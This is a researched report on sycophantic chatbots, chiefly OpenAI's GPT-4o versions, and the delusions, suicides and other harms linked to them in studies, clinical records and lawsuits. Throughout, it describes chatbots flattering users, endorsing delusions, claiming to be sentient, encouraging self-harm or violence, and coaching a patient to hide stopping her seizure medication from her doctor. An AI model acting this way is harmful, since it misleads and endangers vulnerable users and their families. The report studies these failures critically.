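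People rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. They also trusted the chatbot more after it had agreed with them, so an agreeable chatbot may gradually gain influence over a user. The café calculation leaves this out because it counts every reply the same.

The researchers randomly assigned people to each kind of reply, so the experiments show that the advice itself changed people's judgements, and that one conversation is enough to do this. They don't show how much of the change came from the approval. There was no neutral group for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, and some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The effects were smallest when the dispute was real, which suggests caution in applying the larger numbers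 to everyday life. But the researchers also designed the experiments to limit risk to the participants, so the results are little guide to what happens to people in serious trouble.

The chatbot's verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms behind AI-associated delusions, suggests that feeling understood may itself lead a user to accept what the chatbot writes, regardless of the content. The experiments give that idea little support for a short exchange, but they don't settle what months of friendliness might do. The review also points out that people use "sycophancy" for several things, including agreeing with a belief, elaborating on it, gushing and mirroring emotions. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from gushing without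 making it any less ready to agree.

### A month of daily use

Longer experiments are rare. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, they measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

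The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so the link between heavy use and poor outcomes does not prove that heavy use caused harm. They adjusted for how people had scored at the start, which helps, but a person whose month was going badly for some other reason may have turned to the chatbot more often. There was also no group that went without a chatbot. The study, which appeared in March 2025, a month before HH, did not compare a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one or measure whether anyone had come to believe something false, so its null result does not show that sycophancy is harmless.

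### Nineteen people's chat logs

Deliberately giving people delusions would be unethical, so researchers have to study people who have already had them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by their chatbot use. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages.

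The researchers drew up 28 codes, each for one kind of message, such as the user expressing isolation or the chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to score each message against the codes. They then checked 560 messages themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.61 among the human coders and 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority.

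That is respectable for such subjective material, but Gemini tended to find too many matches. In the half of the sample that the researchers drew at random, it found a match 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high. The counts of users' suicidal and violent messages are more reliable, because two researchers reviewed every match.

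With that caution, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it attached grand significance to the user or their ideas. One person came to believe that they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another brought it articles and friends' accounts that contradicted their belief, and the chatbot helped to explain this evidence away. The Bayesian model doesn't include this effect, because its user never hears from anyone but the chatbot.

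Moore and colleagues report in one passage that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures include messages that restated what the user had said, which a good listener also does.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged the violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's main results, but in 17% according to another passage.

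Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both declared their love and written more. Both explanations fit the logs.

The study cannot establish that sycophancy caused the delusions. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so they were certain to find some. They had no comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots at length and stayed well. Such users might have received just as much praise. Two of the 19 people in the study also supplied nearly half of the messages, which skews the sample.

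It is hard to tell from the logs how quickly a spiral can start. The 11 dated logs each cover at least 346 days, far longer than HH was in service. Where the model is known, 81% of the messages involved GPT-4o, but OpenAI used that name for many versions. HH may have started or worsened some of these spirals, but these users were talking to other versions most of the time.

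## What happened to users and the people around them

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who went through a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not explain how they found these people or what they counted as a crisis. The figure is therefore evidence that such crises happen and can be fatal, but it does not show how common they are.

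OpenAI does not deny the problem. Altman wrote on X that serious problems can arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that this may understate the risk, since some studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

### Later counts

The largest count comes from the Human Line Project, the support organisation that supplied some of the chat logs described above. By May 2026 it had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. The group hears from people who already blame a chatbot, so its total depends partly on how well known it is. The article also describes a BBC investigation of 14 people who reported delusions after using chatbots, some of whom belonged to the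 Human Line Project. One of the 14 had become absorbed in Grok.

Clinicians have reported smaller numbers from their own practice. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reported in January 2026. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and thought chatbots had intensified delusions in two of them before the crimes. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with chatbots. Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* relays a Wall Street Journal report on Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who had treated 12 such patients in hospital and three more as outpatients.

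Searches of medical records are more systematic. Aarhus University's *New research* describes one that covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. The researchers found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism, and identified 38 patients whose illness chatbot use seemed to have made worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Chatbots may have helped some other patients, for instance to understand their symptoms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks there are many more harmful cases than these 38, because a case appears in the records only if somebody writes it down. He had predicted in 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions, which is a good reason for another group to investigate too.

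For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and found 73. Three raters judged that 28 of these had "AI psychosis", a descriptive label and not an official diagnosis. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had ever talked to a chatbot. Counting all 73 patients as cases of AI psychosis would have given more than twice the number the raters identified.

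Most of the 28 cases of AI psychosis date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy, but by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors had begun to ask about them. Adding these counts together could count some people twice. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients could easily be among the 28, and a member of the Human Line Project could also appear in a newspaper's total.

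### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, according to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which his parents filed in August 2025. He first used it for help with homework and later told it about his life. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm, alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

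Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported the complaint's allegations that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his own mentions. His parents say that the chatbot was discussing methods with him by January 2025, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries date his first conversations about suicide to March.

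OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The company argued that he had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. But after his parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

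Both sides' numbers could be right. The 1,275 mentions of suicide presumably include messages that urged Adam to call a crisis line, and 100 such messages do not make up for one that advised him to keep his plans from his family. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT did both. The messages it wrote when Adam might have turned to someone else matter most, but outsiders can't check them because OpenAI gave the court his full transcripts under seal, as it told PolitiFact.

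### Beliefs that later collapsed

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, became convinced in May 2025 that he was living in a computer simulation, after weeks of talking to ChatGPT. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* includes an exchange in which he asked whether he could fly if he fully believed he could, and ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall. His delusion later lifted.

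The same month, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. He had used it for a couple of years for things like weight-loss tips and checking whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. In KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brooks describes how the chatbot began to credit him with a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective.

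ChatGPT then told Brooks that his mathematics could break encryption, the codes that protect private data. He came to believe this, and also that he had found a message from aliens and that ChatGPT was sentient. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States. Nobody answered, and he began to doubt. He then took the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. Brooks had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. He says he had no mental health problems before.

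Meanwhile, another New Yorker, who goes by his middle name, James, was spending $900 on a computer meant to house ChatGPT without OpenAI's knowledge. He still believed he was rescuing the chatbot when he came across Brooks's story in the New York Times, and within a few paragraphs he recognised his own experience in it.

Brooks and James both learned the truth from an outside source, but the user in the Bayesian model has no such source. People with a psychotic delusion usually keep it despite strong contrary evidence, so Brooks may have been more misinformed than ill. He had good reason to trust the chatbot for things like a shepherd's pie recipe, and it then misinformed him badly.

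Some people do become ill. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a university student in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then asked it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them.

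The student entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff later gave him sedatives against his will. Doctors found no drug use, no physical illness and no personal or family history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving the ward he had no symptoms and was working full time. Because doctors examined him, this case is much better documented than most, but it is only one case.

### Harm to other people

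In April 2026 a woman in California anonymously sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* sets out her allegations. After months of using the chatbot, the man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody took the cure seriously, ChatGPT suggested that "powerful forces" were watching him. In July 2025 she told him to stop using it and get professional help. Instead he consulted ChatGPT, which gave him the highest possible rating for mental health.

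According to the complaint, he then used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports that described her as disturbed, abusive and dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. The model's fluency matters here, unlike in cases of flattery, because few people could write a series of convincing psychological assessments on their own.

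The most serious allegation is that OpenAI flagged the man as a threat, and that a member of its safety team reviewed his account the next day and restored it. One of his conversations was titled "Violence list expansion". He later sent the company repeated, frantic requests for help, copying in the woman. In one he claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers at once, too fast to read them. In November she filed an abuse report. OpenAI replied that the report was serious and that it would investigate, but she says she heard nothing more.

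In January 2026 police arrested the man. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of making bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon, but he was unfit to stand trial and went to a psychiatric facility. OpenAI says it is reviewing the lawsuit and has blocked the relevant accounts. It agreed to keep him off the service but refused the plaintiff's other requests, such as a warning if he tried to come back. The arrest and charges are established facts, but the account of his conversations and of the decision to restore his access comes from the complaint. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI noticed the danger and then let him back in, so better detection would not have prevented the failure.

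Edelson PC describes a related allegation in lawsuits over a shooting. The lawsuits claim that the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account and continued the same conversations, and that OpenAI again took no action. The company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly.

Users' family members have also been harmed. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues summarise a press account of "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice in March 2025. She came to believe that her true partner was a guardian called Kael who lived on another plane of reality. In April this led to a physical fight with her husband, and they later divorced.

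### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. The drug lamotrigine controlled her seizures but sometimes made it hard for her to find words. *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (Cara, 2026) reports that Amazon laid her off in November 2025, which left her a few months to find a new job or risk losing her chance to stay in the United States. She was afraid she would do badly in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her lamotrigine dose.

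Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor, but eventually drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping lamotrigine completely and encouraged her to continue when she had doubts. On 29 January it allegedly told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment. She declined a blood test that would have revealed the falling level of the drug, and ChatGPT praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". By 10 February she had stopped taking the drug and was reporting exhaustion, trouble speaking and possible seizures, and ChatGPT reassured her that these were only withdrawal symptoms.

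She died around 12 February. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. An OpenAI spokesperson called her story heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. This is true, but that version, GPT-4o, was a current product throughout the events, and OpenAI retired it on 13 February, about a day after she died.

### The cases and the withdrawn update

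The dates of these cases mostly rule out HH, the version withdrawn in April 2025, as the cause, although news reports often mention its rollback. The table compares the dates with the version of ChatGPT in service at the time. GG is OpenAI's internal name for the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was the default before HH and again after it. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, but some users could still use GPT-4o until the following February.

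The table also includes the death of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama who began using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024 and died by suicide in June 2025. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that GPT-4o fed her religious delusions and encouraged her to end her life. OpenAI did not answer a request for comment from Dupré (2026), who reported the lawsuit.

| Case | Dates | Version in service | Basis of the account |
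|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Use from September 2024; death on 11 April 2025 | Earlier versions, then GG for about the last two weeks | Death not in dispute; OpenAI denies causing it |
| "Allyson" | March to April 2025 | An earlier version or GG, possibly HH at the end | Press account that psychiatrists summarised |
| Østergaard's patient | Eight weeks around April 2025 | GG, possibly HH | Clinical case report |
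| Eugene Torres | Several weeks, up to May 2025 | GG, possibly HH at the start | Press account with part of a conversation |
| Allan Brooks | From May 2025 | GG | His own account |
| Christian Faith Madison | Use from December 2024; death in June 2025 | Several versions, including HH for a few days; GG at the end | Her family's complaint |
| Stalking case | Delusions by July 2025; arrest in January 2026 | GG in July; later GPT-4o alongside GPT-5 | The victim's complaint; arrest and charges |
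| Bowen Wan | January to February 2026 | GPT-4o, no longer the default | Her parents' complaint; the New York Times had all her chats |

Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began to release HH. Brooks asked about pi after the company had withdrawn it, and Wan asked about her medicine more than eight months later. A few people used HH before its release, in the A/B test, so the dates do not rule it out for everyone. HH could have contributed in several of the other cases, but none of these histories falls entirely within the five days it was in service.

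HH may still have caused harm. Most of these crises took weeks or months to build, so five days was hardly long enough for one to begin, develop fully and be reported in a newspaper. Anyone HH pushed a little further into an existing delusion would appear in the records, if at all, as a user of GPT-4o.

The dates suggest that HH exaggerated an existing fault. In March 2025, weeks before HH's release, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received many odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

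### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Newspapers' choices about which cases to cover affect what the cases look like as a group. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) were about a death by suicide. In the New York Times count, deaths made up about 6%. The two figures measure different things, since several articles can describe one death, but they differ enough that neither should be taken as showing how a crisis usually ends. Lawsuits also attract coverage, and 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned one.

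The articles also left out much of what a doctor would want to know. More than half gave no information about the person's earlier mental health. Only four of the 71 mentioned any other explanation for what happened. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and medical or police records in just one.

Prior illness is the most common of those other explanations. OpenAI relies on it in the Raine case and has said publicly that its defence includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. If he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, the chatbot cannot have caused those thoughts, but it could still have made him more likely to act on them. Bad encouragement is most dangerous to vulnerable people, so an earlier illness counts against the claim that ChatGPT created the risk, but much less against the claim that it increased the risk.

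A clean psychiatric history is also limited evidence that a chatbot triggered someone's psychosis, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, often as a young adult, and many have no history before it. In the Vanderbilt records, 60.7% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, a significantly larger share than among the other patients. This could be because chatbots trigger psychosis, or because younger patients, who are more likely to be in a first episode, use chatbots more.

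It can be hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use or illness came first. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has many ideas, and a chatbot is available at any hour, so heavy use can be an early symptom. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" from online media when doctors diagnosed psychosis. He began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot only later, while his treatment was having little effect. The student with the stock-market method is a more plausible case of chatbot use contributing to illness, because his heavy use began with a thesis. Still, mania can build up gradually, and nobody knows exactly when his began.

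Sceptics also point out that delusions borrow from the technology of their day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients once believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio, and later from television. On this view, the technology has changed but the illness is the same. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it fit this well. But the comparison fails for patients who did have conversations, because a radio does not answer. The commentary itself acknowledges that a fluent, responsive system is new and that going along with a delusion is dangerous.

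OpenAI objects that the Raines' lawyers quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats. A legal complaint is written to win a case, and a few alarming lines from months of conversation could misrepresent the rest. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help is also selective.

Complete logs partly answer this objection, because such messages were common in the 19 people's logs and not limited to a few excerpts. A related paper on how the delusions continued in the same logs concluded that users may have a strong influence in starting a delusion, while the chatbot acts as "a flywheel that perpetuates the delusion over time", as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

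Clinical notes suggest the same. The Vanderbilt raters classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" for 64.3% of the patients with AI psychosis, meaning that it had mostly reinforced distorted ideas the patients already had. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. In another of the cases that Becker's Behavioral Health lists, a healthcare worker came to believe, after two nights with a chatbot, that her dead brother was communicating with her. She was also restless and taking medication for ADHD.

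*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, argues that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. That is true of the case reports alone, which have no comparison group. But the experiments on quarrels and number games had one, and they showed that agreement makes healthy people surer of themselves. It would be surprising if the same agreement had no effect on a person who was losing touch with reality. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it reasonable to conclude that chatbots worsen psychosis. There is much less evidence that they cause it in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

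Bowen Wan's case is easier to judge in one respect, because it does not depend on whether a conversation can make a person psychotic. Her parents describe specific medical advice, which she followed, and a kind of death that uncontrolled seizures make more likely. The New York Times had access to more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, so the evidence is not limited to passages chosen for a complaint. It is still uncertain whether the advice led to her death, because she had her own strong reasons to stop the drug, and sudden death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medicine.

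Even clear evidence that a chatbot contributed to harm does not show that a particular faulty version did. A version's excess harm is the harm beyond what would have happened without it, and without HH, most users would have been talking to GG. No individual case provides a comparison between the two. Brooks came closest when he took his mathematics to Gemini and got a different answer. But he was also starting a new conversation, without the weeks of mutual encouragement, and a new chat with ChatGPT might have disappointed him just as quickly.

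## What the April 2025 rollback left in place

GG, the version OpenAI restored in April, was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the recent updates Altman had complained about. A still older version would presumably have flattered people less, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When GG came out in March, Willison noted that it had reached second place on LM Arena, a public ranking of models based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. Flattery may have helped it place so high.

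The length of the exposure window therefore depends on which fault one counts.

| Fault | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH's extra flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | About 5 days |
| A sycophantic GPT-4o as the default model | Late March 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Over 4 months |
| A sycophantic GPT-4o anywhere in ChatGPT | Late March 2025 | 13 February 2026; 3 April for some organisations | 10 to 12 months |
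| Readiness to go along with delusions, in any GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 32 months |

OpenAI's accounts of the episode were about the first row. But GG was the default for roughly 25 times as long as HH, so it could have done as much total harm at a twenty-fifth of the daily rate. The third row assumes that OpenAI did not fix GPT-4o's sycophancy in the meantime, and the fourth depends on tests of the original 2024 model.

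If every chatbot is somewhat sycophantic, then by a strict enough standard no window ever closes. This is a fair objection to the last row, but it is less convincing for GG, because OpenAI's chief executive called GG too sycophantic while the company was restoring it.

### GPT-5 arrives and GPT-4o returns

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, but the improvements took time. On 7 August the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

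Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his Reddit post: "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Public complaints brought back a sycophantic model in August as fast as they had helped to remove one in April, which took less than a week.

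OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen. In October, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers can now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

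The people who protested were naturally those most attached to GPT-4o, and some of them may have benefited from it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot can help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that some users could grieve for it as they would for a friend. This is a good reason to warn people well before removing a model, but a weaker reason to keep it indefinitely, because someone in a delusional spiral is likely to be very attached to the chatbot that reinforces the delusion.

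### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had more of the personality people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it gave no safety reason for the removal.

Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That estimate is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the daily number at hundreds of millions in 2025. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could still select it, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so didn't have that option.

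Admirers of GPT-4o protested again. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. A user wrote on X that every model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, though business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

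Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Some users were already using the API to build their own versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 17 February as the shutdown date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API's name for the version used in ChatGPT. Developers had received three months' notice, the normal minimum for such a model. OpenAI's policy allows faster removal for safety reasons, so the company evidently treated GPT-4o as an old product rather than a dangerous one.

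As of December 2026, two versions of GPT-4o from August and November 2024 are still available through the API. OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027, although some developers may be able to arrange continued access to a model after its shutdown date. Both versions are older than GG.

### John Jacquez

John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, sued OpenAI in January 2026 over a delusion that lasted through several versions of ChatGPT. Futurism interviewed him and described his complaint. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Futurism's request for comment. What follows is his allegation.

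Jacquez has schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with the symptoms of a mood disorder. He had been in hospital three times for his mental health before he used ChatGPT, but says he was stable from 2019 to 2024. Then he asked ChatGPT about a "mathematical cosmology" he believed he had discovered. His family doubted it, but ChatGPT told him it was important. He went into hospital again in September 2024.

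In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations. Within a day, according to transcripts in the lawsuit, the chatbot was telling Jacquez that it was a conscious being called Amari and that his cosmology had brought it to life. He stopped sleeping, burned himself repeatedly and threatened suicide. His family involved the police, and he spent about four weeks in inpatient and intensive outpatient care.

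On 17 May, more than two weeks after the rollback, Jacquez told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while he was in hospital and short of sleep. ChatGPT replied, "That vision was not hallucination — it was revelation." The rollback was unlikely to cure him, because his delusion began months before HH and the rollback replaced the model but left the new memory feature in place.

He began to doubt his beliefs in August, when GPT-5 arrived and he noticed that it engaged with him differently. The change plausibly helped, because the new model offered less confirmation and its different manner could have reminded him that he was using a product. But he was also seeing more and more reports about people with similar experiences, and he eventually sought help from the Human Line Project. It is unclear from his account how much each of these contributed.

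A new model could not undo what had already happened to Jacquez and his family. His sister and her children had moved out of the family home, and he no longer looks after the children. He and his brother are not speaking, and he has burn scars. When he sued, he hoped the case would get GPT-4o taken off the market. He would probably not have asked for that in the spring of 2025, because by his own account he then believed ChatGPT far more than his family.

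### A new model in an old conversation

A model that takes over a retired model's conversations has to respond to everything the old one wrote. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), of the City University of New York and King's College London, tested a very similar situation in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*.

One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, ChatGPT took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee record evidence for the simulation. The researchers gave this transcript to five models as though each had written the chatbot's half, and added a new message, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication. They repeated the test with only the first 50 turns and with no transcript.

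Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written each one. The risk score covers behaviour such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and the safety score covers behaviour such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Released | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
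| GPT-4o (original) | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without a transcript to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 and Claude became more protective as the transcript grew. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies, which made it easier to change direction without seeming to betray Lee. A replacement model can therefore help somebody in the middle of a spiral, but being newer isn't enough, since Grok and Gemini were a year and a half newer than GPT-4o and did no better.

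The GPT-4o in this study was the original release, not GG or HH. It flattered Lee only mildly and was the least warm of the five models, but it readily accepted his delusions. This finding is the evidence for the longest window in the table above. It also suggests that OpenAI could have given users a friendly model that didn't dangerously agree with them, though the GPT-4o that people protested about was a later, warmer version.

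The study has only one fictional user and, in nearly every case, one reply per model to each message. Still, the gap between the safer and riskier models is too large for a few odd replies to explain. The transcript also gives reason for concern about GPT-5, because the researcher made it with that model in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Although the researcher was deliberately leading the chatbot towards a delusion, GPT-5 went along.

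### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 after working with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies than the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians also compared the updated model's replies to difficult conversations with GPT-4o's and found smaller reductions.

| Subject of conversation | Reduction from August GPT-5, in actual use | Reduction from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test: acceptable replies, August and October GPT-5 |
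|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians judged that the October model would still give 61 undesired replies about psychosis or mania for every 100 that GPT-4o gave. The cases were deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But the automated test, which also used hard cases, showed a much larger drop in unacceptable replies, from 73% to 8%, even though it compared the October model with a newer model than GPT-4o.

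Some of this difference may come from the choice of conversations, and some from the scoring, because OpenAI used its written guides to good and bad replies both to train the model and to measure it. The clinicians' figures are probably more reliable, but they are not precise either, since clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which should have protected people who still chose GPT-4o. Bowen Wan's conversations about stopping her epilepsy drug came about three months after OpenAI announced this change. If her parents' account is right, the safeguard either missed those messages or did not help enough. A request for a dosing schedule may not have looked like a mental health crisis.

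### Independent tests

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an early outside comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published by far the largest test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and automated judges scored the conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of them, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5). Transluce also found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

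Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so its figures may not match what people saw in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study from April 2026, supports this concern, as it found large differences between the API and the chat interface. It also tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT itself, which is closer to what users had. There too, GPT-5 showed less sycophancy and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. Since three quite different studies found an improvement, it is safe to conclude that OpenAI's later models are better, even if the size of the improvement is uncertain.

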